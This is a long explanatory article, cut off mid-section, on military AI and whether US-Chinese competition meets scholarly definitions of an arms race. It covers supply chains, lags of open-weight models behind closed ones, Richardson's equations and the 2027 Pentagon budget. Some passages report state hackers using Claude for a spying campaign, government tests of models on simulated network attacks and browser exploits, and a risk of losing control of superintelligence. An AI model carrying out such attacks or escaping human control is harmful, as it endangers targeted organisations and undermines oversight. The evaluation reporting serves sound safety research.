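# AI arms races between states and the private suppliers of models and data

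## What military AI is and who makes it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or intelligence agencies use. It includes office chatbots, software that proposes targets, and weapons that choose targets themselves. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and several smaller states are adopting it fast. Commentators often call this an arms race, meaning roughly that each side arms because the other does, though experts disagree about whether the label fits. Private companies supply much of the technology, and many of them built it for civilian customers, unlike the makers of most earlier weapons.

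Most AI today is machine learning. Engineers adjust a very large set of numbers inside a program (its parameters, or weights) until it gives good answers on example data, rather than writing its rules by hand. The finished program is called a model. Some models are small and do one thing, such as finding ships in satellite pictures. Others are huge and general, like the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. People who argue about military AI often have these huge, general models in mind, even when the weapon they are discussing uses a small, specialized one.

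### Five uses

Armed forces use some of their AI for office and logistics work, such as drafting memos, summarising regulations and predicting which spare parts will run out. In December 2025 the Pentagon (the US defence department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) opened GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use commercial chatbots. The first was a version of Google's Gemini.

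Militaries also use AI to analyze intelligence. Drones and satellites collect far more images than people can look at. In April 2017, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video.

Maven later grew into a decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes actions, such as striking a particular target, for a human to decide on. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used it, as the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, cite the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They divide an operation into three stages: leaders decide to start it, staff work out the targets,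 and operators use particular weapons against them. Decision support belongs to the middle stage and is not a weapon. This distinction blurs if one officer has to approve a long list of proposals in a short time, because the software's ranking then determines most of what happens.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the 1980s the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy fielded the shipborne Close-In Weapon System, both of which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. More recently, in September 2026, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps prepared a group of drones to fly as a swarm in an exercise at Fort Bragg. Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, so it is a mistake to ask simply whether any of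 these systems is autonomous. They also point out that a model on board a weapon has to be narrow and well-bounded. They see no clear benefit yet from putting a large language model there, and doing so would greatly increase the testing needed to show that the weapon works.

The fifth use is cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model, Claude, to do almost all of the hacking in a large spying campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a reported case from August 2026 in which suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and urges Washington to speed up work on AI for cyber attack and defence, so its claims that thresholds have been crossed deserve some scepticism.

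### From the chip to the analyst

Several kinds of company contribute to each of these systems. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. Model suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models. Data suppliers provide the training examples, which for many military tasks are labelled data (images, video or text marked with the correct answer). Integrators build the models and data into systems that work on military networks. The best known is Palantir, the software company that makes the Maven Smart System. Some firms fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains Gemini.

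Suppose an analyst wants to know which vehicles have arrived at an airfield since yesterday. She types the question into the integrator's software and doesn't see how it finds the answer. The software checks that she has the clearance, fetches yesterday's and today's satellite images, cuts them into tiles and sends the tiles to an image model on a server in a secure data centre. Chips there run each tile through the model's weights, and the model returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.91". The software discards boxes below a cut-off score, compares the two days, and puts the new arrivals on a map. A language model may then write a two-line summary. The analyst looks at the picture and decides whether she believes the result.

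Mistakes can enter at most of these steps. Suppose today's image contains 40 vehicles and the model draws 50 boxes, 36 of them around real vehicles. It has found 90% of the vehicles, but 28% of its boxes are wrong. A higher cut-off removes some false boxes but also some correct ones, and a lower cut-off adds both. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and the analyst may never learn who did. If the labelled pictures all came from deserts, the model will probably do worse in snow, and the analyst may not know this.

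Companies also have some power over the military at each link in the supply chain. A cloud company can run short of capacity, and a model supplier can update a model, retire it or attach conditions to its use. The military can avoid some of this by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the advantages: the user can host the model privately, no data goes back to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it. AISI had ordinary users in mind, but an army has stronger reasons than most to want these advantages. It still needs chips to run the model. Of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China,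 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

### Dual use

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, owned the laboratories, and controlled the uranium and plutonium. Stealth aircraft came from a private company, Lockheed, but the US government paid for the work, kept it secret and was the only customer. With AI, the military is one buyer among many, and the product was usually designed for someone else. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) writes that national security needs drove other military technologies and federal money developed them, while commercial industry funds and advances most AI for civilian purposes.

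People usually call technology that suits both civilian and military purposes dual-use. Older dual-use technology tended to move from the military to civilians, which people in the defence business call "spin-off". The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS for its own forces, and civilians benefited later. Pentagon research money paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The opposite movement, from the civilian market into the armed forces, is called "spin-on". A frontier model is a very clear example of spin-on, because the model that summarises intelligence reports can have exactly the same weights as the one that helps a student with an essay.

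China's developers are also commercial firms, although the state's policy of military-civil fusion aims to draw civilian companies and universities into military modernisation. One example is Z.ai, which makes the GLM series of open-weight models. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, but investors expect a very large civilian market and by mid-July 2026 valued the company at $65 billion.

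A defence ministry cannot keep the technology to itself, because the company that makes it wants to sell to everyone, and a rival can buy access under a false name or download an open-weight model. Commercial release dates determine when new capabilities become available. A supplier with millions of other customers can also refuse terms that a traditional arms maker would have to accept.

The contrast with older weapons has limits, though. Defence agencies paid for much early AI research. Labelled pictures of tanks and software for classified networks have few civilian buyers. The dual-use description fits frontier models best. It fits the small models inside missiles and drones less well, because a weapon maker has to train and test them for one job.

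### Where the United States and China stand

American companies make the strongest models that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on 3 December 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that the same model holds the record on Epoch AI's index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first on that index, so the lead passed from two American models to a third.

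All of these models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and sells access. Leading Chinese developers have more often published theirs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest among open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, with 337. Raschka measured how far behind an open-weight model was by counting forward from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads among open-weight models by about three months, so the gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States, although people often use one as a stand-in for the other.

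Even this single comparison gives different results depending on the date used. Kimi was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and the lag has grown by a day every day since, as it will until someone releases a better open model. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting to that date gives 52 days.

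Other testers get longer gaps. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its general index from January to May 2026. AISI looked only at hacking, as did Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Months behind |
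|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available at each date | General index | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |

Only some of the spread comes from testing different models at different times. AISI and CAISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI put it 5 months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it 8 months behind overall. The gap depends on both the skill tested and the length of the task. AISI's short tasks are 70 separate problems, with five attempts at each. One of its long tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old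 closed model on the short problems but only an older one on the long attack. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the answer. Old tests become too easy to separate the best models, so the research firm SemiAnalysis splits the history into eras and uses benchmarks for the earliest one that nobody would choose now. Two indexes from the same firm can also rank models differently. Willison reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, which the firm designed for comparisons over time, Kimi was level with Fable 5.1.

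A gap of months can also mean a large difference in ability if the leaders have just made a jump. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, from two American models. Three months later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, the American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

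A model that trails the leading ones can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A lag of three to eight months is also short by the standards of military procurement. Bowne found the Pentagon far behind the commercial sector in putting AI to use. If that is still true, a force that makes good use of a model several months old could be better off than one still negotiating for the newest.

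These figures also don't cover everything the two militaries might have. Companies keep some models unreleased, and Raschka acknowledges that some of those may have reached the same scores earlier. The tests also leave out the narrow models that steer drones and sort radar returns, so the United States could lead by three months in general-purpose models and by more, or not at all, in weapons.

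## What counts as an arms race

Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, which could be true with or without an arms race between the two countries. Rivals may be close together because each is straining to beat the other, or because both are buying a useful new thing at about the same time. Political scientists have tried for decades to distinguish these situations, mostly in the case of warships and nuclear missiles, and they still disagree about how to define an arms race.

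### The main definitions

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace published the definition of an arms race that matters most in the argument over AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes it as requiring "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of at least two nations. The growth must come from "the competitive pressure of the military itself", not from unrelated domestic causes. Each nation's foreign and defence policy must depend heavily on the other's, and their capabilities must be "roughly comparable". Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% growth, a little over seven years at 10%, and about three years at 25%.

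In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined whether arms races lead to war. He fitted a smooth curve to each major power's military spending, used the curve to estimate how fast spending was rising before a dispute, and multiplied the two rivals' rates. The score is high only when both rates are high. For example, rates of 10 and 10 give a score of 100, while rates of 20 and 1 give 20. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes.

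That difference is large, but the index measures only simultaneous fast growth on both sides, so it would also give a high score to two countries that were both arming against a third. The strategist Colin Gray raised a more basic objection in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982). States arm against the countries they expect to fight, and wars seldom break out between countries that had never thought of each other as enemies, so he expected some arms build-ups to precede wars whether or not they caused them. Wallace himself concluded, fairly cautiously, that an arms race is at the very least an early warning of war.

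Gray had earlier offered a looser definition in a 1971 article, quoted in *Arms races and other pathetic fallacies* (Gray, 1996). Under this definition, the parties see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their weapons rapidly, and shape their forces with general attention to what the others have done and may do. It doesn't require parity or a minimum level of spending, and it counts better weapons as well as more of them. Counting quality matters a lot for AI, because an army can replace its software with something much better without changing its budget much.

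Grant Hammond, another political scientist, proposed a narrower definition in 1993, with eight conditions. *An Arms Race in Southeast Asia?* (Koh, 2016) reproduces them. They include growth in defence effort above 8% a year, an explicit target for the ratio of one side's weapons to the other's, and the aim of dominating the rival through intimidation. Hammond searched about a century and a half of history and found four arms races, all over by 1922. Hammond did not count the American and Soviet nuclear build-up. The nearest entry is the space race of 1957 to 1969, which Hammond classed as a race in technology rather than weapons. The definition is probably too narrow, since it leaves out the example most people would think of first. Gray called the 8% figure arbitrary and several other conditions too hard to measure. He then abandoned the whole concept, including his own 1971 article.

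Barry Buzan and Eric Herring agreed with much of Gray's criticism but kept the term "arms race" for one end of a scale. They use "arms dynamic" for all the pressures that make states acquire armed forces and change the ones they have. At the other end of the scale, states replace old equipment and keep roughly their existing position, which Buzan calls maintaining the military status quo. There is a grey area between the two, and Andrew Tan, in a book extract in Perlego's online collection *The Arms Race*, discusses Buzan's warning that rapid innovation blurs the boundary. States modernise quickly when technology moves quickly, even if no particular rival alarms them, and from outside this looks a lot like racing. Military AI is a very clear example of this problem.

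In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser asks instead whether building up arms is a state's best option. He argues that if a state's situation requires more arms, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. Otherwise, the build-up makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely. On this view, showing that a competition is an arms race does not show that anyone is making a mistake.

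### Four tests

These definitions yield four tests: military purpose, abnormally fast growth, reaction to a particular rival, and rough parity.

Whether spending has a military purpose depends on who is paying and what for. A company's spending on a consumer chatbot does not count, even if an army later buys it. The army's purchase might count, however.

The growth test can give different answers for different periods, although it looks like the easiest test to apply. Koh reports that military spending in Southeast Asia rose by 8.8% in 2015, which is above Hammond's threshold. From 2006 to 2015 it rose by 57%, or about 5% a year, which is close to what Wallace considered normal. Koh also cites two other scholars on the problems with spending totals: conscripts cost less than professionals, governments define military spending differently, some subsidise their arms makers, some lie, and a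 rising total may come from one service while spending on the others stays flat.

Testing for reaction means asking what a state would have bought if its rival had done nothing. Planning documents help answer this, and so does a weapon's design if it makes sense only against one opponent's equipment. Gray admitted in 1971 that it is extremely hard to separate decisions aimed at a rival from decisions made for domestic reasons. He added that a rival probably can't ignore a build-up just because it believes the motive is domestic.

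Rough parity is the most doubtful of the four conditions. Vietnam bought six submarines with long-range cruise missiles, largely with China in mind, so it was certainly reacting to a rival. But China spent $214.8 billion on its military in 2015, while all of Southeast Asia spent $39.7 billion. Koh concludes that there was no race, because China could match anything its neighbours bought and then buy more. China does not seem to have reacted to Vietnam. If so, parity matters mainly because equals have to take notice of each other, and it need not be a separate condition. A workable definition of an arms race is two or more states building up military power unusually fast, each largely in response to the other.

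Routine modernisation does not meet the reaction criterion for an arms race, and usually does not meet the growth criterion either. Koh thinks many Southeast Asian governments bought new equipment simply to keep up with regional trends, without hostility towards neighbours buying the same things.

### Richardson's equations

The idea of mutual reaction has a mathematical version. In 1919 Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, described two rival states with a pair of equations:

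dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first state's level of arms is x and the second's is y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure reaction, or how strongly each state arms in response to the other's stock. The numbers a and b measure fatigue, which arises because the more arms a state has, the more they cost and the harder it is to add to them. The numbers g and h stand for grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make each state arm even if the other had no weapons.

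The build-up stops when both speeds are zero, which happens at x = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). If ab exceeds kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and the two states settle at those levels. Otherwise, as long as the grievances are positive, each increase provokes a response large enough to keep the build-up going without limit.

Suppose the two states are identical, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, and both start with no arms. Their stocks stay equal, so both equations reduce to dx/dt = 10 − (1 − k)x. If the reaction k is below 1, each stock levels off at 10/(1 − k), which is 20 when k = 0.5 and 100 when k = 0.9. If k = 1.1, the growth rate is 10 + 0.1x, so each stock grows faster as it gets larger, without limit.

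| Reaction (k = l) | Arms after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 39.3 | 63.2 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 64.9 | 171.8 | No ceiling |

Near the threshold, a small difference in how strongly the two sides react to each other can determine whether their buildup ever stops, but its effect is hard to see at first. After one year, the pair that will eventually stop at 100 has 9.5 units each, and the pair that will never stop has 10.5. Analysts of military AI have to study a competition in its first few years, when they could easily mistake one for the other.

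The model leaves out decision-making. Governments in it can't bargain, bluff, look ahead or attack, and they respond at once to whatever arms the other side has. The model also represents all of a country's arms as a single number, which is hard to do for ships and missiles and harder for software.

Gray thought the simple action-reaction model was wrong about the Cold War as well. The Soviet defence establishment worked to five-year plans and, in his words, "lumbers rather than thrusts and parries". It responded much more to the overall size of the American effort, and to small technical details of American weapons, than to particular big programmes. His main example is Safeguard, a missile defence system that the United States planned in the late 1960s. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would build forces to defeat it. A treaty effectively ended Safeguard in 1972, but the Soviet Union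 deployed such forces anyway. Gray argued that it did so because Soviet doctrine already called for weapons that could destroy American missiles. In Richardson's terms, the critics had mistaken grievance for reaction. Gray was a determined opponent of arms control and had reasons to like this conclusion, but the objection is a good one. Even in this essay, though, he accepted that there was an arms race of some kind, in which the United States had chosen to compete less hard than the Soviet Union.

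### Business competition and the race to superhuman AI

Fierce competition between AI companies for customers is not in itself an arms race. James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, points out that dozens of profit-seeking private firms drive this competition. Earlier arms races were easy to measure by counting battleships or missiles. Lewis thinks revenue and market share are the most reliable measures for AI, and notes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed a great deal.

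People also use "AI race" for a contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some writers believe that whoever gets there first could dominate the world, which would give this contest a finishing line that a naval race lacks. The entrants so far are mostly companies. It is also possible for everyone to lose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a rival might overtake the United States and that the race might start a war, as in past arms races, but also that humans might lose control of the winning system.

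The argument for hurrying AI development still follows the logic of an arms race. Katja Grace describes the usual version in Time, in which a careful laboratory is afraid to pause because a more reckless one, perhaps in China, would then get there first.

A contest to build AGI would become an arms race if two governments pursued it for military power and each sped up because of the other. One step in that direction came in 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. But Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the reaction is not yet mutual. They worry that the United States will race hard enough to make China join in.

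### Scharre's argument that there is no AI arms race

Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known case against the label in 2021. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and not a weapon, like a missile or a tank.
2. An arms race requires military spending or forces to grow much faster than normal.
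3. Military spending on AI is far too small to meet that condition.
4. Private spending on AI is much larger, but most of it does not go into weapons.
5. So the military competition in AI is not an arms race.

Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably satisfy the rest of Wallace's definition, since they are comparable rivals that watch each other closely. His argument therefore depends heavily on spending. He cites a Bloomberg Government figure of $5 billion for AI-related research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, about 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the military that is better at putting AI to use gains the advantage.

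Wallace's test concerns growth, but the 0.7% figure is a share of the budget. If military AI spending doubled in a year, the whole budget would grow by only 0.7%. AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion in a single year to lift the budget's growth from 5% to 10%. By that standard, hardly any new technology could start an arms race until states were already spending heavily on it. Scharre could accept this, since one thing he finds distinctive about arms races is that they consume more and more of a nation's wealth. But people commonly call the British and German competition before 1914 a naval race, which suggests measuring growth within one kind of weapon. One year's figure for AI spending isn't enough to tell whether its growth was abnormal.

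Even if AI is not itself a weapon, states can race to build weapons with it, as they raced to build battleships with steel and engines. Two militaries could be racing to build drones that choose their own targets, for example. But because AI is general-purpose, a national lead in AI is not the same as a lead in arms, and total AI investment is a poor measure of either.

Scharre still sees risks in the competition. He calls it a security dilemma, in which one state's steps for its own safety make others less safe. He also says that the biological sense of "arms race", in which predators and prey evolve to outdo each other, fits a possible contest to automate warfare for the sake of speed. His disagreement with people who keep the term is therefore partly about how to define it.

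### Does the label do harm?

Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that calling this competition an arms race is inaccurate and could be dangerous. She argued that most of the competition takes place across whole economies, and that governments that describe it in military terms may adopt policies that "escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict" (quoted in Mecklin, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*). CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also warned that the narrative of an arms race creates new risks. Scharre advises states to avoid claiming that there is an "AI arms race", because rivals who believe it may skimp on testing.

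Roff is right only if talk of an arms race changes what governments do and the changed policies make rivals more hostile. There is some evidence that the language and the policies go together. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for removing barriers to innovation. But officials who wanted fewer rules anyway would have found the title convenient. Lewis, who dislikes the term as much as Roff does, says that people usually declare an arms race in order to press for more spending, criticise whoever is in office or call for measures to reduce risk. If the term only serves aims that people already have, dropping it would change very little. It probably has some effect of its own, since a slogan that one official adopts for convenience may persuade another, or a reader in Beijing.

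Some writers keep the term on purpose. A Nature article criticized talk of all-powerful AI for fueling competition between nations and helping technology companies escape regulation, a worry close to Roff's. It also called the contest to produce the next generation of AI-powered military technology an actual arms race, already under way. On this view, the label is misleading except when applied to weapons, and avoiding it altogether would hide a real danger.

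Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe go further, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an AI arms race can motivate governance. Rivals share an interest in being able to tell military AI from civilian AI, so the leading states and companies might agree on standards that make the difference visible. If so, admitting that there is a race could be a step towards restraining it. This approach has yet to prove successful, but it is a possible alternative to the chain of events Roff describes.

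None of these replies refutes Scharre's figures, because none uses Wallace's definition. Contributors to the volume in which Vaynman and Volpe appear were not asked to adopt a single definition and did not settle on one. Koh saw the same thing in Southeast Asia, where officials used "arms race" for almost any purchase of weapons. Koh doubted that a stricter academic definition would help policymakers much, but a stricter definition does at least let two people find out whether they disagree about the facts.

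### Hard cases

Suppose two hostile armies buy the same office chatbot within a month of each other. Each would probably have bought it even if the other had not, because a supplier had just released it and civilian offices were already using it. The purchases are therefore routine modernisation, even though they are military AI in the broad sense and use of the chatbot may grow extremely fast. They would become part of an arms race if one army learned that the chatbot had halved the time its rival took to plan an operation and rushed to catch up, and the rival then increased its own efforts in response.

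Two companies that are racing to build the most capable model and have no government customers are not in an arms race, because they are preparing to sell rather than to fight. This holds even though they react to each other constantly and may double their spending every year. Being private does not rule out an arms race. Gray's 1971 article gave the Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers, two unofficial forces that armed against each other between 1910 and 1914, as a clear case of competitive arming. If the companies' governments later bought the models and began to compete over military uses, an arms race could begin then, with much of the technology already built.

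The hardest case to classify is a state that rushes to match a rival programme that does not exist. Its fear and its weapons are real, but only one side is building. Wallace's index multiplies the two sides' growth rates, so it would be about zero. Hammond called such one-sided episodes "panics" and listed ten, including one from 1957 to 1961, when Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that turned out to be imaginary.

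Richardson's equations show how a panic can turn into a race. In the pair whose reaction is 0.5, both states are settled at 20 until a false intelligence report frightens the first and raises its grievance from 10 to 25. The first state then builds up to 40, and the second, which had planned no buildup, responds by going from 20 to 30. If the first state discovers its error, both drift back to 20, at least in the model. Until then, though, it sees its rival arming, just as the report said. With AI the error might take longer to discover because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

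## Does the competition in military AI meet the definition?

Scharre's case against the label relied on the American budget for 2020, which included about $5 billion for AI research and development. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect commanders across the services, and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) introduces part of the AI money with the words "To win the AI arms race". That wording is weak evidence of an arms race, but the larger sums requested are a reason to run the growth test again.

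### The American budget

| $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon budget | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
| Part of it passed through reconciliation | 1.8 | 151.5 | 350.0 |
| AI and command networks | No matching total | No matching total | 58.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | No matching total | No matching total | 54.0 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | No matching total | 0.2 | 54.6 |
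| Government-owned AI computing, equipment purchases only | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |

The Pentagon published its 2027 AI and autonomy totals without figures for earlier years, so only narrower budget lines can be compared across years. The line for buying government-owned AI computing had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would receive most of the drone money, had $225.9 million in 2026, according to *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The budget lines overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

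Most of the increase depends on a vote that may never happen. The Pentagon wants $350 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate majority pass budget measures without the other party's votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), this part of the request includes nearly all the money for Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's main drone programme, and $46 billion of the AI money. Without reconciliation, no more than $12.5 billion would remain for AI and $14.8 billion for autonomy.

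A congressional committee called this way of paying for major defence purchases "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). By 12 November the full request looked unlikely to pass (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). A week later Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the extra money into the regular budget, with drones among their priorities. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

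If Congress approved everything, AI and autonomy would pass even a strict version of Wallace's growth test. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a $102.5 billion reconciliation request for them, which alone would add about 10% to the whole 2026 budget. But the Pentagon describes most of it as a multi-year investment, and spread over five years it would add only about 2% a year.

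If Congress approved none of it, the remaining $12.5 billion for AI would still be two and a half times the 2020 figure. That is growth of about 14% a year, or roughly 10% after inflation, which is at Wallace's threshold. The two totals don't cover quite the same things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that American spending on military AI has grown unusually fast however Congress votes.

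### Why AI spending is hard to isolate

The Pentagon's overview lists the $58.5 billion as money for AI in one part and as money for AI and command networks in another. About $46 billion is for data centres and computing equipment. Another $6.8 billion is for putting AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion is for the Maven Smart System and a related network for directing fire, and $2.2 billion is for research. All of it has a military buyer, so it passes the test of military purpose, but much of it may end up supporting office work.

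The drone money is even harder to interpret. Of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned vehicles, many of which may be piloted by humans over radio. Another $14.4 billion is for defence against drones, $13.5 billion is for logistics, and $4.3 billion is for training, personnel and similar support. Only $4.5 billion, or about 8%, is for the software and controls that let machines work together, which is the part most clearly about autonomy.

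Other budget lines probably include AI spending that isn't labelled as such. A missile programme's budget, for example, can cover a target-recognition model without listing it separately. The Pentagon also wants $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", the details of which are secret. A credible estimate of American military AI spending would therefore have to be a wide range.

China publishes no comparable figure. Its public defence budget contains very little detail, and its government usually restricts information about sensitive military technology. Military-civil fusion also makes the spending harder to count, because some useful research takes place in companies and universities with civilian funding. Even if Beijing wanted to publish a total, its officials would struggle, as the Pentagon's do, to separate AI from the equipment around it.

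### Total military spending

The next best measure is total military spending, as estimated by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The changes below are adjusted for inflation. The last column shows the growth since 2016 spread evenly over nine years.

| Country | 2025 spending | Change from 2024 | Change from 2016 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +11% | 1% |
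| China | $336 billion (estimate) | +7.4% | +62% | 5.5% |
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | +5.9% | +96% | 8% |
| Ukraine | $84 billion (estimate) | +20% | +1,501% | 36% |

The United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025 by Wallace's measure. China's military spending had its largest increase in a decade, but the increase was still below 10%, and American spending fell. The fall is weak evidence about American forces, since it happened mainly because Washington approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts such aid as American spending. SIPRI's Nan Tian expects the fall to be "short-lived" (quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter).

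The Pentagon's budget supports that forecast. It grew by 17% between 2025 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, because of a July 2025 law that also funded what Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn call a wish list of emerging military and nuclear technology. But the budget is the amount the Pentagon is allowed to spend, and some of that money will be spent over several years. If Congress passes roughly the $1.1 trillion that Senate appropriators have proposed for 2027, the budget will grow by about another 9%.

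The United States spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times the year before. That gap is small enough for each to take the other seriously, and their AI models are only months apart, so the competition meets the parity test. It is harder to establish whether each is reacting to the other.

### What China's army wants

The best public evidence on the Chinese side comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines public notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, invites companies to bid for work. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 from a larger collection, and the model translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating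 on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and consulted the Chinese text when analysing those requests.

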